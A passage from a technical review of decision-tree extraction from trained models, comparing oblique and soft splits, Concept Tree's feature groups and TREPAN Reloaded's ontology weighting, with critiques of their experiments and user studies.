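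An oracle can make such trees larger. C4.5 stops splitting near a slanted boundary when it runs out of examples, but ExTree keeps getting new inputs there, and each batch adds more steps to fit. This is probably one reason its trees are large.

M-of-N tests can help in principle. In the diagonal example, a single 9-of-18 test agrees with the network on 95% of inputs. Its literals are $x_1$ above each of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and $x_2$ below each of the same values. But nine single-feature tests do equally well with half the literals, and TREPAN is not supposed to put two thresholds on the same feature into one test when one implies the other. The M-of-N test would compare better with single-feature tests when there are many features, because its number of literals grows in proportion to the number of features.

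### Weighted sums

An oblique split tests a weighted sum of features. The diagonal needs only one such split, $x_1 - x_2 > 0$. An oblique split can also express an M-of-N test. If true is 1 and false is 0, then $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \ge 3$ is the same as 3-of-5. An M-of-N test is therefore an oblique split with yes-or-no inputs and equal weights, and these restrictions make it readable. A doctor can count three symptoms out of five, but can't easily judge by eye whether 0.7 times one measurement minus 0.2 times another exceeds 1.3.

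Li and colleagues describe several methods that build oblique rules or trees from the network's internal units. One of them, EC-DT, works through the layers to reproduce the network's exact boundaries. These methods need the network's weights, so they lack TREPAN's ability to work with almost any classifier.

ExLMT, the successor to ExTree that Dancey and colleagues tested in 2007, still uses the network as an oracle but puts a logistic regression in each leaf, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each class. The algorithm generates its new inputs once, at the start, and fits a logistic model to the whole sample at the root. After each split, it refines the parent's model for each child, using the inputs that reach that child. The internal nodes still test single features, but the boundaries between classes within a leaf can be slanted.

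ExLMT's trees were more accurate than those of both ExTree and C4.5 on all 12 data sets, and on seven they came within one percentage point of the network's accuracy. Their fidelity was also higher overall (p = 0.002 against ExTree). The exceptions were iris and zoo, where C4.5's trees agreed with the network more often, even though C4.5 was trained without the network.

On the diabetes data, C4.5 produced a tree with 12 tests and 13 leaves, and ExLMT one with three tests and four leaves. Both start with blood glucose. For patients above its threshold, C4.5 adds a subtree of 23 nodes, while ExLMT uses one formula for the score of class 0, which appears to mean "no diabetes":

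$$15.49 - 0.13\,\text{pregnancies} - 0.08\,\text{glucose} + 0.04\,\text{pressure} - 0.02\,\text{skin} - 0.13\,\text{mass} - 2.49\,\text{pedigree} .$$

Here "skin" is skin thickness, "mass" is body mass index and "pedigree" is a score for family history. One extra point of body mass index has the same effect as about 1.6 extra points of glucose, a trade-off that single-feature tests could only approximate in steps. It is unclear why higher blood pressure counts towards "no diabetes". The pedigree score has the largest weight, but the size of that weight means little unless one knows how much the score varies.

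Dancey and colleagues consider this formula at least as comprehensible as the subtree, but they call the comparison between whole trees subjective. They did not test comprehensibility with readers.

### Soft splits

Oblique splits replace the steps in the decision boundary with sloping lines, but they still switch abruptly from one branch to the other. Soft splits avoid this in the same way fuzzy splits do, and they let gradient descent adjust all the splits at once.

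*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies this to surrogates that imitate a network near a single input. The method generates variations on that input, gets the network's outputs for them, and fits an ordinary tree, giving closer variations more weight. It then converts the tree into a small network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. For the split "$x$ above $t$", a hard tree's unit would output 1 or −1, while the soft version outputs $\tanh(\gamma(x-t))$, where a larger $\gamma$ makes the split sharper. Finally, gradient descent fine-tunes the splits and leaves to match the original network's outputs. This step is essential. In a two-feature example, the converted tree's boundaries were badly misshapen before fine-tuning.

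The main experiment used networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. Fidelity here is $R^2$ on inputs near the one being explained, so the figures are not comparable with TREPAN's percentages of agreement.

| Data set | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
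| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on every data set. On diabetes and Ames housing, the linear surrogate also beat the ordinary tree by a wide margin. One would expect this if the network's output is close to a slanted plane near each input, because an ordinary tree has to approximate the slope with steps. On Ames housing, the linear surrogate also beat the soft tree.

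A second experiment added hidden layers to the network step by step. Soft trees still outperformed ordinary ones. The linear surrogate's $R^2$ fell most steeply, often to below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. The size of this decline is uncertain, because the linear surrogate never scored below 0.24 in the main experiment, where every network had four hidden layers.

Soft splits make the tree harder to read than the word "tree" suggests. The experiments set $\gamma$ to 1. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, an input at 0.7 gives the unit a value of only 0.20, where a hard split would give 1. With $\gamma$ at 10, the value would be 0.96. With splits as soft as those in the experiments, several leaves contribute to each answer, at least before fine-tuning, although *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* says that a user can still trace a path from root to leaf.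 In the experiments, the explanation was a list of feature importances instead of a path. For handwritten digits, these lists varied more between repeated runs than an ordinary tree's did, with an average similarity of 0.82 compared with 0.96.

### Deeper networks

A network's depth alone doesn't determine whether a decision tree can approximate it, because a method that uses only the network's outputs has to match its function, not its layers. TREPAC's ten-node trees matched BERT-large, a much deeper network than any of Craven's, almost perfectly because the network's behaviour on that one sentence template was simple. Li and colleagues doubt that a model as limited as a decision tree can approximate a deep network.

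For images, finding meaningful features is harder than choosing the kind of split, because a test on one pixel's brightness means almost nothing to a reader, whatever the form of the split. Li and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that finds parts of objects in a convolutional network's later layers and builds a tree from them. Other methods extract a tree for each layer and combine the trees, but the combined rules can become long and redundant.

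Another option is to change the network, as Wu and colleagues do by adding a training penalty that favours networks a small tree can imitate. Li and colleagues say that such penalties reduce accuracy somewhat, but Burkart and Huber cite a faster variant by Schaaf and Huber, who report no such loss. Craven's objection to special training also applies here, because the tree explains the new network rather than the one someone already has.

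### Finding out which split a network needs

A user with an existing network can use its outputs to choose the kind of split. The easiest first step is the comparison suggested earlier, between a tree with M-of-N tests and one without. If the fidelity of both levels off too low, the user can next fit a linear model to the network's numerical output in the leaf with the most disagreements between tree and network. A good fit points to a slanted boundary, and a formula in that leaf may replace a long subtree while the rest of the tree keeps its ordinary tests. If the fit is poor, a soft tree may still follow the network, but it will be harder to read.

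## Restricting each split to one group of related features

Renard and colleagues designed Concept Tree for data with many correlated features, where both single-feature tests and M-of-N tests can mislead a reader. It keeps TREPAN's M-of-N tests but takes all the literals in a test from one concept group, a set of related features such as measures of employment.

### How correlated features mislead

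Economic data often contains several versions of the same measure. The database in Renard and colleagues' experiment has US consumer prices for all items, all items less food, all items less shelter, and all items less medical care. If these rise and fall together, they split the data almost equally well. A tree learner picks the one with the highest gain in the sample, however small the margin, so the reader sees one price index that looks decisive and can't tell that the others would have done almost as well. Renard and colleagues call this a "false sense of simplicity".

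Another problem is that an M-of-N test can mix unrelated features, because TREPAN's search accepts any literal that raises the gain enough. One test might count a fall in employment, a rise in housing permits and a change in the Swiss exchange rate, a combination that matches no concept economists use.

A tree can even split on a feature that has no effect at all. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a quantity that depends on six of twelve features. The first four features have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and the rest are independent. The design determines how strongly each feature correlates with the quantity:

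| Feature | True coefficient | Correlation with the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 5 | 0.82 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 0.80 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.78 |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | −5 | −0.36 |
| $x_7$ | −2 | −0.15 |
| $x_8$ to $x_{12}$ | 0 | 0 |

The first split in a tree depends only on how each feature relates to the outcome by itself. Judged that way, $x_4$, which has no effect, looks far better than $x_5$, which has a large one. When the trees in Strobl and colleagues' forests could choose among several features, their first splits used $x_3$ and $x_4$ more often than $x_5$ and $x_6$. This advantage mostly disappeared further down the trees, where the path had often already split on $x_1$ or $x_2$.

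TREPAN's query instances partly protect against this. The instance model draws each feature independently, so among query instances at the root, a feature that doesn't affect the network's output is uncorrelated with that output. However, the network then has to classify combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a month in which prices rise sharply but prices excluding food fall.

Query instances don't help if the network's choice between two features was arbitrary. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, a standard importance score can put income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. They also proved that for correlated features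 like these, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They propose averaging over many models and reporting ties. A concept group is somewhat like a tie inside a tree, since it shows that employment matters without singling out one measure of it.

How much harm a correlated stand-in does depends on what the tree is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can accept either of two correlated features as long as they stay correlated, but someone who wants to know which feature to change cannot. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* makes a similar point about importance scores in genetic studies, where extra credit for correlated markers can be useful because it may help to locate the variant that matters.

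### Forming the groups

Every feature belongs to exactly one concept group. The groups can come from an expert or from the data.

For the expert version, Renard and colleagues took groups that already existed. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, assembled 134 monthly indicators of the US economy and sorted them into eight groups:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Output and income | 17 |
| Labour market | 32 |
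| Housing | 10 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 14 |
| Money and credit | 14 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 |
| Prices | 21 |
| Stock market | 4 |

The group names need care because readers will rely on them. McCracken and Ng's list puts the ten housing series under "Consumption and Orders", although all of them count housing starts or building permits. Some features also fit more than one group. Hourly earnings, for example, are in the labour group but could also fit with prices, since a wage is the price of labour.

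The automatic version clusters features greedily. It takes them one at a time and adds each to a group if its correlation with every member is at least 0.9 in absolute value. A feature that fits no group starts a new one. Using the absolute value allows a measure of employment to share a group with a measure of unemployment, so an M-of-N test can combine "employment falls" with "unemployment rises".

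The result can depend on the order of the features. Suppose four features have these correlations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 |

If the algorithm takes the features in the order A, B, C, D, B joins A. C is close enough to B but not to A, so it starts a new group, and D joins it. The groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. In the order B, C, A, D, C joins B. A is not close enough to C, and D is not close enough to B or A, so A and D each form their own group. The groups are {B, C}, {A} and {D}. A test can count B and C together only with the second order, even though the data are the same.

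Merging the most correlated pair first would remove the dependence on column order except when pairs tie, as they do here. A simple check is to shuffle the columns, rerun the clustering and see which groups stay the same. Renard and colleagues suggest trying other clustering algorithms but don't report such a check.

Even with a correlation of 0.9, two jointly normal features fall on opposite sides of their medians 14% of the time. So if a network's answer depended only on whether one feature was above its median, a tree that instead tested whether the other was above its median would have a fidelity of 86%.

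### One search per group

The Concept Tree changes a single step of TREPAN. At each node, the algorithm:

1. takes one concept group and searches for the best M-of-N test that uses only its features;
2. repeats this for every other group;
3. splits on whichever of these tests has the highest information gain.

Of the 392,084 ways to choose three of the 134 indicators, the restriction allows only 9,362, or 2.4%, because all three must come from the same expert group. The restricted tests take fewer bits to write down than ordinary M-of-N tests, since there are fewer of them to tell apart. Renard and colleagues instead describe the two kinds as having the same informational complexity, meaning that they take the same number of bits.

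The restriction can also reduce the computation needed for the search. Craven's worst-case bound on that computation grows with the cube of the number of features. With eight equal groups, the bound for each search is 512 times smaller, so the total for all eight is 64 times smaller. The groups in FRED-MD are unequal, so the total there is only about 38 times smaller, and the labour group accounts for about half of it.

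That saving assumes that the search can keep adding literals until it runs out of features. Renard and colleagues capped the number of literals at five or fewer, so each search made at most four additions. With that cap, eight searches over small groups try about as many changes in total as one search over all the features, so the groups probably saved very little time in their experiment.

Renard and colleagues also allow each group to be used only once on any path from the root to a leaf. They present this as TREPAN's principle, but Craven restricts individual features rather than whole groups, and only in M-of-N tests. His rule would let a second test on the same path use other labour-market features. Sampling would be just as easy, because DrawInstance requires only that no two M-of-N tests share a feature. Renard and colleagues call their own rule "probably too severe".

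### The macroeconomic experiment

The task was to classify more than 700 months by whether the US unemployment rate fell from the month before (class 0) or not (class 1). The black box was a random forest of 200 trees, which averaged 82% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

Renard and colleagues compared TREPAN with both versions of the Concept Tree, allowing up to one, three or five literals per split. They limited trees to ten nodes. In their outline of the algorithm, this limit includes leaves, so a tree has at most five splits if the program matches the outline. They set the minimum sample at a node to 100, compared with 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

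| Literals per split | Method | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept Tree, expert groups | 65% ± 9 | 63% ± 4 |
| 1 | Concept Tree, correlation groups | 71% ± 6 | 68% ± 6 |
| 1 | TREPAN | 74% ± 7 | 75% ± 9 |
| up to 3 | Concept Tree, expert groups | 76% ± 4 | 69% ± 9 |
| up to 3 | Concept Tree, correlation groups | 75% ± 5 | 72% ± 11 |
| up to 3 | TREPAN | 72% ± 6 | 68% ± 8 |
| up to 5 | Concept Tree, expert groups | 73% ± 2 | 71% ± 4 |
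| up to 5 | Concept Tree, correlation groups | 71% ± 8 | 70% ± 8 |
| up to 5 | TREPAN | 71% ± 4 | 67% ± 5 |

(The text of the paper names the correlation version as the best with up to five literals, but its table shows the expert version ahead on both measures.)

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five folds. With up to three literals, the expert version's fidelity is 4 points higher than TREPAN's, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Each fold has only about 140 test months, so chance alone would make fidelity vary by 3 or 4 points from fold to fold. Renard and colleagues accept that these results don't show which method is best. The table does suggest that the groups do little harm to fidelity once a split may hold several literals, even though they forbid almost all combinations of features.

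With one literal per split, the expert version averages 65%, the correlation version 71% and TREPAN 74%, though the differences are again within the noise. The once-per-path rule may explain this order. If the root tests a labour-market feature, the rule bars the other 31 from the entire tree, because every path passes through the root. Correlation groups are much narrower, so a split on one of them leaves most labour-market features available. TREPAN has no such rule for single-feature tests. Running the expert version with Craven's rule would test this explanation.

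Renard and colleagues also print one tree from each method, with up to three literals per split. The expert version has a labour-market test at the root, and they conclude that labour-market indicators matter most to the forest, then output and income, then consumption. In the correlation version, one group contains both civilian employment growth and total nonfarm employment growth. TREPAN's tree uses the first on the left below the root and the second on the right. Without the group, a reader might wonder why the two branches use different measures, when the learner could probably have swapped them.

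The example of mixed tests is less convincing. Renard and colleagues note that most nodes of TREPAN's tree combine features from different expert groups, but eight of the nine features in the top three nodes are about the labour market. An economist could therefore have reached the same conclusion from TREPAN's tree, and grouping the features mainly makes this pattern easier to notice.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

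The forest's labels for the training months were almost certainly the true classes. With the default settings that Renard and colleagues used, each tree in the forest grows until its leaves are pure, on a random sample that includes any given month about 63% of the time. A clear majority of the trees were therefore trained on any given month and reproduce its class. The surrogates learned from these labels, so their upper splits are practically the same as those of trees trained directly on the data. The forest could provide new information only through query instances, which the algorithm adds only at nodes with fewer than 100 months.

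This affects all three methods alike, so the comparison between them is still fair. It may partly explain why fidelity is so low. Even the best average, 76%, means the tree and the forest disagree on about one month in four. Labelling several thousand query instances at every node, as Craven did, would have been a better test of extraction.

Renard and colleagues also do not report how often the forest predicted each class, so we cannot compare the trees' fidelity with that of a constant prediction. If the forest predicted "did not fall" for 65% of the test months, a single leaf with that prediction would match the fidelity of the expert version with one literal per split.

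The evidence on readability is even weaker. The paper says that economic experts judged readability, but it describes no reader study, questions or scores. A small study could give economists one of the two trees and ask them to predict the forest's output for new months, or to name the indicators the forest relies on. Timing their answers would also show whether the group names help.

Labour-market features were to be expected at the top, because the class is derived from the unemployment rate, which McCracken and Ng list in the labour group. The inputs cannot have included the rate's change in the same month, since one split on it would have been almost perfect and TREPAN's single-feature trees were only 75% accurate. The labour group is also the largest, and a search over 32 features has more chances to find a high gain than a search over four. A useful control would be to shuffle the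 indicators into random groups of the same sizes. If the resulting trees were equally faithful, the meaning of the expert groups would only help readers understand the trees, but if they were less faithful, the expert groups would be capturing something about how the forest works.

Finally, the black box was a random forest, not a neural network. A random forest is built from single-feature thresholds, so its boundaries run at right angles to the feature axes, which makes them easier for a tree to imitate. There seems to be no published test of Concept Trees on another model or data set, so it is unknown whether concept groups work as well on a neural network.

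### What the groups leave unsolved

Correlation groups make the choice between similar features less of a problem, because they show the reader which features could replace one another. But an M-of-N test gains little from counting features that nearly duplicate each other. Expert groups provide more varied evidence and have names the reader knows, but the choice between two near-duplicates within a group is still arbitrary, and the tree doesn't show which of the 32 labour-market features are interchangeable. One could use expert groups for the splits and print a list of each literal's close correlates beside the tree.

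Grouping also leaves TREPAN's sampling as it was, and near-duplicates make the sampling problem worse. Suppose a group has three yes-or-no features that always agree in real data, and each is true half the time. If the instance model draws them independently, the share of inputs that pass each test is:

| Test | Real data | Query instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 2-of-3 | 50% | 50% |
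| 3-of-3 | 50% | 12.5% |

All three tests split real data the same way, so the value of M doesn't matter there. But they split query instances very differently, and the search will choose M based on how the network classifies combinations that cannot occur. An economist might then wrongly treat "at least two of three" as meaningful.

TREPAN could also use the groups to generate more realistic inputs, though Renard and colleagues do not try this. Instead of drawing each feature separately, it could copy all of a group's values from one real month, choosing a month at random for each group. This would preserve the relationships within each group and lose only those between groups. To generate inputs that reach a given node, the algorithm would choose each group's values from the months that pass the path's tests on that group. Because no test involves more than one group, it would never have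 to discard an input. This would work poorly at nodes where only a few months pass, because the same values would keep recurring.

A Concept Tree also still approximates a network's slanted boundary with steps, and it loses some of the help that M-of-N tests gave. Suppose a network predicts that unemployment will not fall if at least two of these happen: hiring slows, interest rates rise or share prices drop. TREPAN can express this rule in one split. The three features belong to different groups, so a Concept Tree needs five splits, which would use all the splits in the tree from the experiment above.

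Grouping would not make extracted trees fully reproducible either. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) tested whether filtering out confounded features makes tree-based models more stable. The filter removed no useful information, since performance over 127 data sets was statistically indistinguishable from that of a tuned learner without it. But it helped only where confounded features caused the instability. On most data sets, the main causes were noise, small samples or the existence of many about equally good models.

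It is easy to measure how much of this instability remains. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares the features that trees split on across folds and repetitions. These features varied much more for ordinary decision trees than for trees chosen to represent a whole random forest, though the predictions of both kinds were about equally stable. A similar test for a Concept Tree would check whether the same group appears at the root each time. Renard and colleagues had trees from five folds and could have reported this. If the groups stay the same while the literals inside them change, readers can trust the tree's choice of groups but not its choice of literals.

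### Grouped features in other methods

Other researchers have built trees with grouped splits, but they learn them directly from data instead of imitating a trained model. In *Classification tree algorithm for grouped variables*, Poterie, Dupuy and colleagues base each split on a weighted sum of the features in one group, with a penalty on the weights. These oblique splits can follow a slanted boundary within the group, but the reader has to interpret weights instead of a count. The method also gives each group an importance score. Such a tree could also be fitted to a network's answers.

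*Classification of multivariate functional data on different domains with Partial Least Squares* (2022) adapts Poterie and colleagues' approach to features that are whole curves, and lets groups overlap. Overlapping groups would solve the problem of hourly earnings, which could then count as both a labour-market feature and a price. In a Concept Tree, overlap would complicate the rule about using a group once, but a rule about individual features would still work.

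*Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees* (2024) also splits on groups, but mainly to keep together features derived from the same original feature. In its data on embryo growth, species becomes a set of yes-or-no features, one for each species, and the ranges of incubation time and temperature form two more sets. TREPAN turns discrete features into literals in much the same way, so users whose features are uncorrelated might still want to group literals by the feature they came from.

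Most work on using feature groups to explain an existing model concerns importance scores rather than trees. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) says that methods that handle groups and work with any model are rare and little studied. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still lists correlated inputs as a significant challenge, and warns that they can distort both the surrogate and any later analysis of it.

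A Concept Tree may omit a group of features even when the network is sensitive to each of them. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) studies models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and scores a group by the average size of its members' combined contribution. When two features had conflicting effects, the group's importance fell towards zero as their correlation approached one. In the simplest case, a model's output is $x - z$ and the two features are nearly equal, so each contributes a lot but together they contribute almost nothing. A tree fitted to real data would probably leave that group out, which is reasonable for the inputs seen in practice. However, the network's output would still change substantially if $x$ changed and $z$ did not, and only inputs that break the correlation would reveal this.

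## Preferring features that stand for general concepts

Concept groups limit which features can appear together in a split, whereas TREPAN Reloaded favours features that stand for general concepts. It judges how general each concept is using an ontology, a formal description of a domain that orders its concepts from general to specific. Confalonieri et al. presented the method in *TREPAN Reloaded* (2020). They tested its trees on readers, which Renard and colleagues did not do with theirs, so the 2020 study gives the most direct evidence on whether a change to TREPAN's splits makes its trees easier to use. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) added two more tasks to the user study.

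### An ontology of loans

The 2021 paper illustrates the idea with a small part of an ontology about loans:

- AbstractObject, PhysicalObject and Quality are kinds of Entity.
- Loan is a kind of AbstractObject, Person a kind of PhysicalObject, and Gender a kind of Quality.
- Male and Female are kinds of Gender.
- Every LoanApplicant is a Person who has applied for a Loan.

In the ontology's logical language, the last statement is LoanApplicant ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan. A program can use statements in this form to infer facts that nobody wrote down, such as that every LoanApplicant is an Entity.

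The team wrote two full ontologies for the study, one with 28 concepts for loans and one with 29 for heart disease. They linked each data set's features to concepts in its ontology.

### From generality to information gain

A concept is general if many other concepts fall under it. Confalonieri and colleagues turn this into a number called information content, which is low for general concepts and high for specific ones:

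$$\text{IC}(X) = 1 - \frac{\log|\text{subconcepts of } X|}{\log|\text{all subconcepts in the ontology}|} .$$

The subconcepts of $X$ include $X$ itself and an impossible concept that nothing satisfies, which logicians treat as a special case of every concept. A concept with nothing else beneath it therefore has two. TREPAN Reloaded then reduces each feature's information gain according to its information content:

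$$\text{gain}'(X) = \big(1 - \text{IC}(X)\big) \times \text{gain}(X) .$$

The paper counts 13 subconcepts in the loan example, 12 of them under Entity and two under LoanApplicant. The same formula applies to Gender, which has four subconcepts (itself, Male, Female and the impossible concept).

| Concept | Subconcepts | Information content | Gain multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
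| Gender | 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LoanApplicant | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A split on LoanApplicant with a gain of 0.20 bits would count as only 0.054. (The paper prints 0.04 for Entity, but its formula gives 0.03. Its definition also seems to give 14 subconcepts in total instead of 13, which would change LoanApplicant's figure only to 0.74.)

The multiplier, 1 − IC, is the logarithm of a concept's subconcept count divided by the logarithm of the total. The total is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Gender's count is four and the count for a concept with nothing beneath it is two, so Gender always gets exactly twice the weight, however large the ontology is. The more specific feature is chosen only if its gain is more than twice Gender's.

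The weights therefore depend on how much detail the ontology's author included. Suppose the author lists eight kinds of employment under Employment. Employment then has ten subconcepts and 3.3 times the weight of a concept with nothing beneath it. If the author leaves the eight kinds out, Employment loses this advantage, even though the network and the data are the same. Confalonieri and colleagues acknowledge that different people might describe the same domain in more or less detail, but they don't test how much this changes the trees.

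They favour general concepts on the grounds that people know them better. They cite a 1976 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, but its best-known finding is that people do best with categories in the middle, such as "chair", rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". It is also unclear whether the finding applies here, because gender and marital status are different facts about an applicant, and choosing gender does not replace a specific idea with a broader version of it.

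### Did the trees use M-of-N tests?

The trees probably didn't use M-of-N tests, though the paper doesn't say. It defines the changed gain for a single feature and gives no rule for an M-of-N test whose literals come from concepts of different generality. It mentions only single features, such as gender, marital status and self-employment, in describing the two small loan trees. The results are therefore poor evidence about how well people read M-of-N tests.

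One could extend the method by multiplying the gain of a whole test by the average weight of its literals. That would be a new algorithm, and its trees would need to be evaluated separately with readers.

The study's version of TREPAN also differs slightly from Craven's. As outlined, it orders the waiting nodes by information gain, while the version in Craven's thesis uses reach and fidelity.

### The user study

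The team recruited the 63 volunteers from among students, friends and acquaintances. The participants were well educated (28 had a doctorate), and 47 said they were somewhat familiar with decision trees.

For each of the two domains, the team trained a network with one hidden layer and extracted six trees from it. Each algorithm produced a small tree (up to 10 internal nodes), a medium one (11 to 20) and a large one (21 to 30). Of the participants, 34 worked with the loan trees and 29 with the heart disease trees, without knowing which trees came from which algorithm. They had four tasks:

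- **Classification:** use the tree to classify a person whose details appear in a table.
- **Inspection:** judge a statement about the tree, such as whether education affects a man's eligibility for a loan.
- **Comparison:** look at two trees of the same size and rate which is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** work out what a refused applicant could do to get a different answer.

The averages favoured TREPAN Reloaded throughout. Confidence and ease of understanding are ratings from 1 to 5.

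| Task | Measure | TREPAN | TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43.25 s | 24.29 s |
| | Confidence | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| | Ease of understanding | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28.35 s | 21.25 s |
| | Confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
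| | Time | 117.46 s | 57.83 s |

(The 2020 paper gives longer inspection times, 35.90 and 26.55 seconds, but the relative difference is almost the same.)

For the first two tasks, the team fitted regression models that allowed for differences between participants, between tasks and between trees of different complexity. The ontology had a significant effect on all four measures:

| Measure | Effect of the ontology | p-value |
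|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | z = 3.70 | .0002 |
| Time (correct answers only) | F(1, 594.95) = 51.75 | < .0001 |
| Confidence | F(1, 689) = 14.38 | .0002 |
| Ease of understanding | F(1, 690) = 39.90 | < .0001 |

In the comparison task, participants preferred the TREPAN Reloaded trees when the trees were small (z = 2.69) or medium-sized (z = 2.98). For large trees, the only significant effect was in the loan domain (z = 2.05, p = .04). The paper reports p-values of .0007 and .0002 for the first two results, but those z-scores correspond to about .007 and .003.

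The empowerment results are more mixed. Participants answered faster with TREPAN Reloaded (F(1, 30.59) = 13.10, p = .001), but the improvement in correctness was significant only for loans (z = 2.50, p = .01). Even with TREPAN Reloaded, a third of the answers were wrong.

The biggest weakness is that all 756 answers concern the same 12 trees, of which each participant classified and inspected six. The models account for some people being better at the tasks than others, but not for one tree happening to be clearer than another for reasons unrelated to the ontology. The p-values are therefore good evidence that other people would do better with the ontology versions of these particular trees, but weaker evidence about the next tree that TREPAN Reloaded extracts. With only six pairs of trees to compare, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.03 even if participants had done better with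 the ontology version in every pair.

The difficulty of the questions could matter too. If a tree doesn't test education, a reader can quickly see that education has no effect on its answer. Answering the same question takes longer when the tree tests education on some paths. The paper does not describe any attempt to match the questions for difficulty.

Confalonieri et al. (2020) published the participants' answers, data on the trees and the analysis scripts in *Understandability of Global Post-hoc Explanations of Black-box Models*, so other researchers can look into both problems. A new analysis could treat each tree as a source of variation.

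### Syntactic complexity and measured understanding

Earlier sections used the number of nodes and literals as a stand-in for readability. This study makes it possible to compare a measure of that kind with how people performed. Confalonieri and colleagues define the syntactic complexity of a tree as

$$U(n,b) = \alpha\,\frac{n}{5} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{b}{25} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of leaves, $b$ is the total number of branches on the paths from the root to every leaf, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The constants come from an earlier study of what makes trees comprehensible. A balanced tree with four leaves has a $b$ of 8, since each leaf is two branches from the root. A chain with four leaves has a $b$ of 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9, so it counts as slightly more complex.

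More complex trees led to more mistakes (z = −3.47, p = .0005), slower answers (F(1, 594.51) = 92.42) and lower ratings for ease of understanding (F(1, 690) = 104.67). Complexity slowed inspection more than classification, which makes sense because classifying one person means following a single path, while inspection can require reading much of the tree.

But complexity doesn't explain the advantage of TREPAN Reloaded. Its trees were only slightly less complex on average, at 2.63 against 2.89 for loans and 3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease, and the models already allow for that difference. Trees of the same size and shape can evidently differ a lot in how easy they are to use. Counting nodes is reasonable for comparing trees that test the same features, but it can mislead when the features differ. The formula also ignores the number of literals in a split, so a 5-of-10 test would add no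 more complexity than a single condition.

Confalonieri and colleagues credit the more general concepts with helping readers, but a shorter list of features could also explain the benefit. TREPAN Reloaded drops every feature that the ontology lacks, and a tree that reuses a few familiar features may be easier to use however general they are. Running ordinary TREPAN on the same shorter list could separate the two explanations. If readers did just as well with those trees, the weights would not have helped.

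### What happened to fidelity

The ontology had little effect on average fidelity:

| Data set | Fidelity, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN Reloaded | Accuracy, TREPAN | Accuracy, TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 92.73% | 92.63% | 82.43% | 80.87% |
| Heart disease | 89.23% | 88.17% | 86.02% | 82.80% |

The drop for heart disease probably amounts to about one patient per tree, since the published percentages match whole numbers of patients out of 93.

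Accuracy fell further, by 1.6 points for loans and 3.2 for heart disease. The 2020 paper has these accuracies the other way round, which cannot be right. The heart disease network was 94.65% accurate, and a tree that agrees with it on 89.23% of patients can be at most 10.8 points less accurate, but the 82.43% in the 2020 version is 12.2 points lower.

### Features missing from the ontology

TREPAN Reloaded sets the gain of a feature to zero if the ontology has no concept for it. The feature then cannot appear in the tree, even if the network depends on it heavily.

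This happened in the paper's own loan example. The ontology has no concepts for credit history or education, so the small TREPAN Reloaded tree leaves both out. It tests gender first because Gender is a more general concept than marital status or self-employment. Some invented gains, with the weights from the example above, show how far this can go:

| Feature | Ordinary gain (bits) | Weight | Changed gain (bits) |
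|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.300 | 0 (not in the ontology) | 0 |
| Married | 0.050 | 0.27 | 0.0135 |
| Gender | 0.030 | 0.54 | 0.0162 |

Ordinary TREPAN would split on credit history. TREPAN Reloaded splits on gender, which has a tenth of the gain.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's network discriminates against women, and receives a tree with gender at the root. In an ordinary tree, the feature at the root had the highest gain, but here gender may be there because of the ontology. Since the weights can only shrink gains, not create them, gender must have had some association with the network's answers in the sample. That is a good reason to investigate, but gender's place at the root is not evidence that it matters more to the network than credit history does.

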